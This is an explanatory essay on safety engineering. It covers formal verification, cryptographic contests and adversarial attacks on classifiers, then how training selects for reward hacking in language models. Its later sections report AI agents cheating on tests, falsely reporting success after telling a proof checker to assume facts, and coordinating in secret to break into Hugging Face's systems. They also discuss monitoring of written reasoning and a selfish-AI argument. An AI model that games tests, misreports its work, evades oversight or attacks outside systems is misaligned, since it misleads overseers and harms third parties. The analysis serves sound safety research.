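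According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the September pause lasted only 11 days, and training restarted on 1 October in environments without internet access. That may have been long enough, since this fault may have been quick to fix. The cancelled release is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI gave up a finished product. But OpenAI may also have been protecting itself, since another incident so soon after the first could have been very expensive.

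In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for companies and governments to coordinate the pace of AI development. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage that attracted the most attention. In it, Amodei says Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well it does what its developers intend). He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead.

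Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn. The blog accepts that some delay was real, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would have been a legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway, so the rise may not have been a reward for caution.

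Amodei thinks markets can reward caution through hiring. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. This is plausible, because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, but he gives no figures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to get the job, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

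Legal pressure is easier to see. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general called "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state alleges that the attack was one of at least 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations, and quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has found the same problem. The same week, OpenAI named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes this to political pressure, while OpenAI linked it to a voluntary agreement with the White House.

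Customers have little information about which developer is safer. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. This is Akerlof's problem, and outside evaluators could reduce it, as boiler inspectors did, if they get enough access and can publish what they find. thezvi thinks the companies have already given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

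These events show that developers can withstand a slowdown of a few weeks, but not that the market rewards them for it. OpenAI acted after public failures, and Anthropic's delay is hard to verify. Better evidence of a reward would be customers leaving a developer after an incident, or paying more for a model that independent testers had found safer.

Amodei does not rely on the market. He wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of development. These would add to liability, much as Shavell recommended. A large enough AI accident could cost more than any developer could pay. If the law made every American developer wait, none would lose ground to another, but it would not bind Chinese developers, which he estimates are no more than 6 to 12 months behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making very advanced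 AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, and would therefore probably need an agreement with China.

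## Proofs and attackers in computer security

Attackers try to break computer systems, whereas a firm's competitors may take its customers but rarely try to break its products. Attackers can also choose when to attack and what input to give the system. Engineers defend against them partly by proving mathematically that a program has no faults of a certain kind, and partly by inviting experts to attack a system before anyone depends on it.

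### Faults that someone is looking for

A program that fails on one input in a trillion would satisfy most users, who might see it fail once in several years. But an attacker who knows the bad input can make it fail at will, as with the sorting network that had one bad pattern.

*Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) explains that a program with a design fault fails every time a particular combination of input and internal state comes up. The fault itself is not random, and the failure rate measures only how often ordinary use produces that combination. Rushby thinks engineers can treat security as a probability in the same way. To do so, they would need to know how often attackers will send the bad input, which depends on whether an attacker has found it yet. Once one has, the failure rate from ordinary use no longer predicts how often the program will fail.

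An attacker may also find the input much faster than by random guessing. Suppose the program misbehaves only when a message begins with one particular sequence of five bytes. There are 256⁵, or about 1.1 trillion, such sequences, so an attacker who guesses a million times a second needs about six days on average. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, and the attacker can see how far each check got, she needs at most 5 × 256 = 1,280 guesses. The search for 40 traits also became short because partial success gave an advantage.

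Software testers also use selection to find flaws. A fuzzer is a program that feeds altered inputs to another program until it fails. Many fuzzers keep any input that makes the target run code that earlier inputs didn't, then alter that input further. Google runs fuzzers continuously on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 2023 they had exposed over 10,000 security flaws. Fuzzing is a form of adversarial testing, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail. Such testing finds rare faults that ordinary random testing would almost never reach.

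Operating systems now also defend programs by placing their data at unpredictable addresses in memory, so an attacker who needs an address has to guess it. Schrom and colleagues think this is probably the most widely used form of deliberate diversity in computing. It works only if there are enough possible addresses. On the 32-bit machines of the early 2000s, researchers could find the right one within minutes by guessing repeatedly.

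### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program may do with every possible input. Another program, called a proof assistant, checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every input, including those an attacker would choose, while a test covers only the inputs that the tester tried.

Much of the work concerns invariants, which are statements that stay true whatever the program does. For example, an operating system may keep a list of waiting programs in which each entry points to the next and the next points back. Engineers prove that the list is correct when the system starts and that every operation leaves a correct list correct. The list must then be correct after any number of operations, in whatever order an attacker requests them. The proof has to cover even operations that have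 nothing to do with the list, because any of them might overwrite it by mistake.

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified an operating system's kernel, the core part that has unlimited access to the hardware. They described its behaviour at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each request to the kernel should do, a more detailed one adds the data structures, and the C code adds the remaining detail. They proved that each level does only what the level above allows, so the C code can do nothing that the abstract specification forbids.

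The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into reusable tools and methods. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts this at half a day of expert labour per line of code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's lines. The team assumed that the rest of the kernel, the compiler and the hardware were correct.

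Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed 144 more. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the team had already found those while proving the detailed specification correct.

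Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the abstract specification is a third as long as the code and uses simpler concepts, so people are more likely to notice its mistakes. This is a reasonable answer for a kernel, whose job is fairly easy to state. But Rushby cites evidence from critical systems such as spacecraft that the most dangerous mistakes are usually in the requirements, and a proof about the code would not correct those.

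The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every kind of code or assumption the proof left out, including the code that starts the machine. This is the project's own assessment, but the contrast is hard to explain unless the proof made a difference.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

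Independent testers have checked a different verified program, the compiler CompCert. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor, so a faulty one can put errors into a correct program. CompCert took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

Researchers at the University of Utah built a tool called Csmith that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the resulting programs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams and found bugs in every compiler they tried. The commercial compilers produced wrong translations within a few hours of testing.

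CompCert had bugs too. Six wrong translations came from its front end, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more bugs arose because the model of the processor allowed an instruction to contain a number too large to fit. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. After that, the researchers tested the newest version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations.

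The researchers also never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake on the same program, whereas the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students often failed on the same inputs. The researchers suggest that most compiler bugs are in the middle stages, where each team represents programs in its own way. If so, voting among compilers should work better than voting among the students' programs did.

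### Bugs at the edges

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Such systems are notoriously hard to get right, because messages arrive late or twice and machines crash halfway through a task. The team found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.
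- Three were in the verification tools. One tool could report an incorrect program as verified if a signal interrupted it.
- Two were in specifications, including one that failed to rule out carrying out the same request twice.

The team searched for over eight months and looked specifically for mistakes in the proved protocols, but found none. Mature systems without proofs had many such mistakes.

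Several bugs came from false assumptions about the network. One server relied on each client request arriving in a single piece, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived. Another relied on the network never losing a message, so a single lost message could hide every later update from some users. A third bug, which would have been the most useful to an attacker, let a client put a line break and a second command inside the name of a piece of data. The server would run the hidden command and then give wrong answers to later requests.

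These were three research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from so few. But the known faults in seL4 and CompCert were also outside the proofs.

### Cheaper proofs

Until recently few companies could afford such proofs. *FM-Agent* (2026) notes that a verified file system took several researchers about a year and a half. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make verification mainstream. Proofs suit language models unusually well because the proof assistant rejects every wrong proof, so a model can try thousands of them without doing any harm. The model then finds the proof by trial and error, even though the finished proof serves the same purpose as careful design.

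The largest test so far is xv6, a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified its kernel in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), using Claude Code, an AI program that writes and runs code. They proved a theorem about the whole system that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the screen can show only those words or one of a few listed errors.

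| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 of them verified | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Human effort on the proof | About 20 person-years | Two authors, 102 days |
| Start-up code and assembly | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Several processor cores at once | Not covered | Proved |
| Every request eventually finishes | Proved | Not proved |

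If both authors worked on all of those days, they spent a little over half a person-year, about a twentieth of the 11 person-years spent on the kernel-specific part of seL4's proof. Maintenance also took less time. After one small change to seL4's design, experts needed about a person-year to repair the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made 26 updates to xv6, and the median repair took the AI 35 minutes, though most of these updates were much simpler than the seL4 change.

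The comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who chose the abstractions for the proof and used tools that other people had spent years building. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* likewise describes an AI that completes many hard steps but needs an expert to manage the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers, but the agents read 174 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Even at 50 cents per million tokens, that would have cost about $87,000.

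*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving everything in seL4 with AI would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Twenty person-years at $200,000 each would cost $4 million, so AI would reduce the cost only two- to fourfold. But the estimate is based on the cost per proof step for benchmark problems, and many steps in seL4 are probably easier.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify encryption software. One module took about six hours of his supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable one. He estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls this single comparison "illustrative only". For most modules, he proved only that they would not crash or read the wrong memory, which is much weaker than proving they compute the right answer.

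Philipp's agents also made mistakes that no proof caught. In one program, the agent swapped two items in the recipe for making a secret key. Every proof still succeeded, because nobody had written the correct recipe into the specification. The first exchange of messages worked, but a standard program at the other end could not read the first encrypted message. Another time, an agent that could not prove some facts told the checker to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed when he reviewed the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich guard against such hidden assumptions by having the proof assistant list every assumption behind the final theorem.

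AI has reduced the work of writing proofs much more than the work of figuring out what to prove. To trust the xv6 theorem, a reader still has to accept about 4,600 lines of definitions and another 21,000 lines that describe the processor.

### Contests among code-breakers

Cryptographers cannot prove that a practical cipher is secure, because nobody can rule out every possible attack. Instead, they try to break candidate ciphers and select from those that survive. The American standards institute NIST has organised this selection as public contests.

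In 1997 NIST asked for a cipher to replace an old standard whose keys were now short enough to guess. Fifteen entries qualified. The entrants had reason to break one another's ciphers, and doing so harmed nobody because the ciphers were not yet in use. At the first conference, in August 1998, cryptographers found an attack on a German entry called Magenta. NIST chose five finalists in 1999, and in 2000 it selected the Belgian cipher Rijndael, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

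Rijndael's designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, had done a good deal of prediction beforehand. In one well-known attack, the attacker changes the input slightly and looks for a change in the output that appears more often than chance would allow. Each such change has to pass through a series of small lookup tables. Daemen and Rijmen proved that any pattern of changes runs into at least 25 of these tables within four rounds of scrambling, and each table passes on the required change with a probability of at most 1 in 64. The whole pattern therefore has a probability of at most

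(1/64)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰

This kind of attack would need more than the 2¹²⁸ possible inputs to break the full ten rounds, so it is hopeless against them. The contest was still useful for finding attacks the designers had not thought of. After more than two decades, the best published attack on the full cipher is only about four times faster than trying every key, which is still impossible in practice.

NIST's next big contest went less smoothly. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break the methods that now protect most internet traffic, so in 2016 NIST asked for replacements. It accepted 69 entries in 2017, and cryptographers broke several within weeks. Twenty-six went on to a second round in 2019 and 15 to a third in 2020. In July 2022 NIST chose four schemes to standardize and kept four others for further study.

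Researchers broke two of the 15 third-round schemes that year. In February Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a secret key of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend. At the end of July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, one of the four schemes that NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both attacks were on the smallest recommended keys. Larger keys could have protected Rainbow but would have made it slower, while no practical key size could make SIKE secure.

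Cryptographers had known the idea behind Rainbow for 17 years and the idea behind SIKE for 11. The schemes' survival over that time was good evidence that familiar methods would not break them. But the failed attacks were weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would have been, because the attackers had all read much the same papers. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE with a 1997 theorem from a part of geometry that few code-breakers knew.

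Under the simple rule for failure-free records, a scheme that has survived 11 years has an even chance of surviving another 11. This may be too optimistic, since the rule assumes a constant failure rate, but one new idea can break a whole family of schemes at once. Some secrets have to last longer than 11 years, and an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them once the scheme is broken. Intelligence agencies may also know attacks they have not published.

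Engineers can limit the damage by using two schemes together, so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this in 2019, when they tested SIKE alongside an established method. When researchers later broke SIKE, the established method still protected the messages from that trial. The two schemes rely on different mathematical problems, so they are less likely to fail together, although a large enough quantum computer would break the older one.

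### Image classifiers

An image classifier can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a tiny deliberate change. A typical test photograph consists of about 150,000 colour values. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size. If random noise moves each value slightly up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about √150,000, or roughly 390, times the effect of one value. An attacker who knows the weights can move every value in the harmful direction, so the score moves by 150,000 times that effect, about 390 times as far as under noise of the same size. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but near any given image they behave enough like one for the attack to work.

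Researchers proposed many defences, and most tested their own. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked by interfering with the attack programs' calculations, for example by rounding colour values so that a program could not calculate which changes to an image would be harmful. The harmful images still existed, and the three researchers found them by using a smooth approximation of the rounding in their own calculations. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The inventors had shown only that one kind of attack failed. Later researchers found that attackers who adapted to a language model's defences also often defeated them, despite the inventors' good results.

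Certified defences replace such tests with a proof. In one common method, the program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the majority answer. A small change to the image barely shifts this cloud of copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If a share p of the copies give the winning answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

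can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and 84% of the copies in agreement, R is about 0.5. The program has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used this method to guarantee correct answers on 71% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, against any change smaller than 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over the photograph would move each value by only a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

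Scores fall when researchers allow larger changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the best certified programs published by 2024 could guarantee about 40% of their answers against an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to eight steps. Defences without a certificate got over 70% right under the strongest standard attacks. The gap may come partly from real safety that nobody can yet prove and partly from undiscovered weaknesses in the uncertified defences.

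A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the stated range. It doesn't protect against someone who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object. Nobody has a formal specification of what a cat looks like, and the lack of such specifications is also a problem for proposals to build AI with proved guarantees.

### Attacks on the assumptions

Attackers who defeat a proved system usually do something that the proof left out. In 2005 researchers proved that the exchange of messages that sets up a secure Wi-Fi connection keeps its keys secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could replay one of these messages to make a device reinstall an old key and reset its counters, which made some of its traffic readable. The theorem was still true because the attacker never learned the key, but its model did not include the moment when the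 device installs the key.

In January 2018, researchers announced the Spectre attacks. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, which affects how long later steps take. An attacker can sometimes work out another program's secrets from these timing differences. The proofs for the seL4 operating system kernel do not cover leaks through timing, so they could not rule out such an attack.

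Defenders can look for false assumptions themselves. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their model of the computer with other implementations, and found 35 differences. For example, their model disk handled requests strictly in order, but the disk in a widely used simulator sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model and repaired the proof. The proof also exposed a bug that the simulator had hidden. The xv6 kernel relied on a setting that the simulator switched on by default but the official standard leaves off, so the kernel would have failed on hardware that followed the standard.

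Testers can also use a proof to decide where to look for bugs. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the code and specifications at the edges of the proofs were usually only a few hundred lines long. The team built tests for these edges and not for the proved code, and the tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Cryptographers similarly divide the work between proofs and attackers. SIKE came with a proof that breaking it would require solving a particular mathematical problem. The proof let attackers ignore most of the scheme's details and concentrate on that problem, which Castryck and Decru then solved.

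## What training selects for in AI systems

Developers of AI systems can't specify exactly what makes an answer helpful, so they choose a way to score answers and let a computer adjust the system until its scores improve. A system trained this way tends to do whatever scored well, which may differ from what its developers wanted.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a long calculation that turns a piece of text into a probability for each word that could come next. People design the overall form of the calculation, called the architecture, and choose the text for training. But the calculation also contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. These start out random, and nobody sets them by hand.

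In the first stage, pretraining, a computer compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right word. If p was 20%, the penalty is about 1.6, and if it was 50%, about 0.7. The computer then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the penalty, and moves every weight a small step in the helpful direction:

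new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η is the step size, and the slope is the change in the penalty per unit change in that weight. This procedure is called gradient descent. The computer can find the slopes for all the weights together with about as much computation as a few predictions take, and developers repeat the procedure over trillions of words.

Developers then train the model on examples of good answers. After that, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a person, another model or a test program scores each attempt. In one common version, the model tries the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, so developers look for tasks the model solves only some of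 the time.

### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Like natural selection, gradient descent produces a complicated working system without anyone planning its parts. Anything that improves the score tends to stay, including shortcuts.

Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that should improve the score. In a model with a billion weights, a random change typically affects the score only about 1/30,000 as much as a gradient step of the same size, and half of random changes make the score worse. Unlike natural selection, gradient descent also works on a single model, so it doesn't need a population in which some members die.

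Training changes an AI system directly, while evolution changes the genes from which a body grows. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify each of the roughly 100 trillion connections in a brain, so genes can only influence how the brain develops and learns. Some researchers therefore compare training to learning during a lifetime rather than to evolution.

Developers also choose the score and can change it if they dislike the result. This is a large advantage over natural selection, which has no overseer, but only if the developers notice that something has gone wrong.

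Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than pretraining is. The model has to produce a successful attempt by chance before training can make similar attempts more likely, and a single score for hundreds of actions doesn't show which of them helped. If an agent (a model that can run commands and use other tools) solves a task after breaking a rule, training may reinforce the rule-breaking along with the solution.

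Gradient descent lies between design and selection. The computer predicts which small changes will improve the score, but nobody has a model that predicts how the finished system will behave in use.

### Flint's case for design

Alex Flint thinks this leaves people without good grounds for trusting trained systems. His 2020 essay *Search versus design* starts with how people write software. A programmer adds code until it becomes confusing, then separates out a piece that does one job and describes that job in a sentence. She can then use the piece without remembering how it works.

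Flint uses the term "abstraction layer" for such a piece together with a simple, accurate description of it. People can understand a car because each part has such a description, and so do the smaller parts inside it. At each level, a person only has to understand a limited amount about how the parts fit together.

Search, in Flint's sense, includes both evolution and gradient descent. It builds things and scores them without reorganising them into understandable parts. Most possible programs for a job are tangled, so a search that rewards only performance will almost certainly produce a tangled one. Even if a network started out well organised, Flint expects that each training step would probably make it less so.

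Flint then asks whether anyone should trust a trained network to sort lists if lives depended on it. Any set of test lists has a longest one, and the network might fail on a longer list, so Flint would want to know what each part of the network does. Flint thinks testing alone is enough only for simple things, and points out that regulators who approve an aircraft want an explanation of its subsystems as well as test results. Since companies can make a lot of money from systems that work but nobody understands, Flint hopes researchers will learn to automate design, so that computers produce systems together with accurate descriptions of them.

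His claim about trust is too strong as a general rule. Evolved sorting networks and Waymo's cars, which rely on trained networks, are exceptions. But a proof that a network sorts correctly needs a precise specification, and a good driving record is useful only if future roads resemble past ones. His argument is more convincing for general-purpose language models, which have neither a precise specification nor any assurance that future uses will resemble past ones.

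### What researchers can explain

Flint knew that Chris Olah and colleagues had, in early work, found parts of image classifiers that detect curves and combine them into circles. He found this exciting but thought that explaining whole networks was still a long way off.

Later research shows that training can produce parts that can be described simply and accurately. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The network turns the numbers into angles and combines them with standard trigonometry, a method nobody had built in.

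In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced calculations inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model picked out possible rhymes for a couplet before it began the second line. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the size of the answer along one route and found the last digit along another. But when asked how it had done the sum, it produced a description of the school method of carrying the one, which shows that a model's explanation of its own calculation can be simple and still be wrong.

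The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of the calculation. They studied a more readable substitute for the model, and this substitute chose the same next word as the original about half the time. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours.

Later that year, researchers at OpenAI tried something closer to Flint's proposal. They trained small models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each part had few connections. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. People could follow these circuits, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

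Flint seems to have been too pessimistic about whether search produces any understandable parts. But he was right that explaining a trained network is hard, and nobody has come close to explaining a whole commercial model.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Without such an explanation, developers judge a model mostly by its scores. But a model can get a good score without doing what the developers wanted to measure, which is called reward hacking.

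Suppose a model attempts hard programming tasks, and developers train it to imitate the attempts that pass the tests. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Honest attempts pass 10% of the time. The model initially cheats in 1% of attempts, perhaps by finding a solution that somebody forgot to delete, and those attempts pass 90% of the time. Each round of training then multiplies the ratio of cheating to honest attempts by nine.

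| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that honestly solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 9% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% | 1% |

The developers see the score rise from 11% to 80% while the model almost stops solving the tasks. If caught cheats count as failures, graders have to catch more than eight in nine of them to stop cheating from spreading. On easy tasks, where honest attempts also pass 90% of the time, cheating has no advantage and stays at 1%. But developers prefer to train on tasks that a model often fails, and cheating helps most on those tasks.

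Researchers can measure this gap by using two graders. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four small models trained on programming-contest problems earned their reward from a grader they could fool. A stricter grader checked their programs but did not affect the training. Commercial developers rarely have a perfect grader, and if they did, they would use it for training.

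Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a model would resist such training if it had first learned not to cheat. They took gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, and trained versions of it to follow written rules, including one never to game an evaluation. They then trained the original and the rule-following versions on coding tasks where cheating could earn a reward. They measured the effect on other tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

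On one set of these tasks, the original model cheated 3% of the time before the training and 38% afterwards. The rule-following versions also learned to cheat, even when Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding them for following the rules. These versions still cheated less than the original on short written tasks unlike the coding tasks, so the earlier training had some lasting effect. The experiment used one small model, and a larger one might keep following its rules more consistently.

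Models from many developers search for ready-made answers even when there are none to find. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, after blocking the network and removing every later version of the code. Nearly every model still searched for the solution, first in the project's stored history and then across the whole disk. Such searches were rare on easy problems.

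Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers, but did not test that explanation. The count may also be too high. For example, it includes commands that list the installed header files, which an honest engineer might also have run because one of the tasks was to fix missing headers.

Some training environments leak the solutions to their tasks. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi describes agents that passed software-repair tasks by finding the published fix. Sometimes the set-up process had left traces of the solution. Xiaomi also found many exploits that it had not seen during training and that its clean-up procedures did not cover.

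Learning to cheat may affect other behaviour too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports on an OpenAI model that learned to cheat on programming tests. As training went on, the model became more deceptive in a test involving tools, while a comparison model became less deceptive. The effect was limited, since the models scored zero on the study's main test for bad behaviour.

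### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. On another, its interim submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts.

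| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The range is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

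METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could also have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied some of those benchmark scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

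### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company while trying to pass a test. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well Sol and an unreleased research model could break into software. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which was supposed to prove that it had broken in. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because the flaw that the agent had to exploit could not be used to break in.

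OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared system for installing software. They sent over 70,000 messages and files within a week. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

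The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and agents got into its internal systems.

OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a main cause of the attack. METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Either way, the attack didn't help the agents cheat, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the extra check. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, while others noted that it was outside their task but carried on.

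OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing tool, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI also admits that it could not make sure every training task was solvable as intended, because tools sometimes failed or had the wrong settings. An agent that gave up on a broken task earned nothing, while one that found a way around the restrictions could earn a reward. Probing for ways around restrictions became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

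This fits the calculation above but does not prove that the rewards caused the attack. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed, and it has not reported training a similar model without them. It also found that the risk of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The model's behaviour depended heavily on how it was run as well as how it was trained.

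Investigators learned most of this by reading the reasoning that the agents wrote before they acted, without having to explain the networks' weights. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Reading the reasoning is useful, but it gives a weaker kind of understanding than Flint wants, since written reasoning may not match the calculation behind it. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it says are often unreliable.

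Besides pausing some training, OpenAI is changing what it rewards. Its graders now give credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should remove some of the advantage of cheating, although training against the cheating that graders catch may also favour the cheating they miss.

### Would competition select for selfish AI?

Companies also select between models, developing and selling the successful ones and dropping the rest. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that this process will favour selfish AI. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out his argument and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine?*.

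Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin described in 1970. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. Animals mainly help relatives and others likely to return the favour, and Hendrycks doubts that advanced AI would have either reason to help people. He expects companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to whichever AI agents work best, and thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and to seek power.

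Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. The result depends on who does the selecting and for what. Developers decide which AI models to build and release, and can reject those that seem selfish. They also understand some of the changes they make and borrow ideas from rival companies, so AI development is less like evolution in the wild than Hendrycks suggests.

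Boudry and Friederich think competition need not change this. Airlines and the builders of nuclear power stations compete too, yet air travel and nuclear power have become safer because customers, regulators and courts punish accidents. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and ways of failing, and its makers understand it less well. Airliners also changed slowly over decades, whereas AI companies often replace their models within months.

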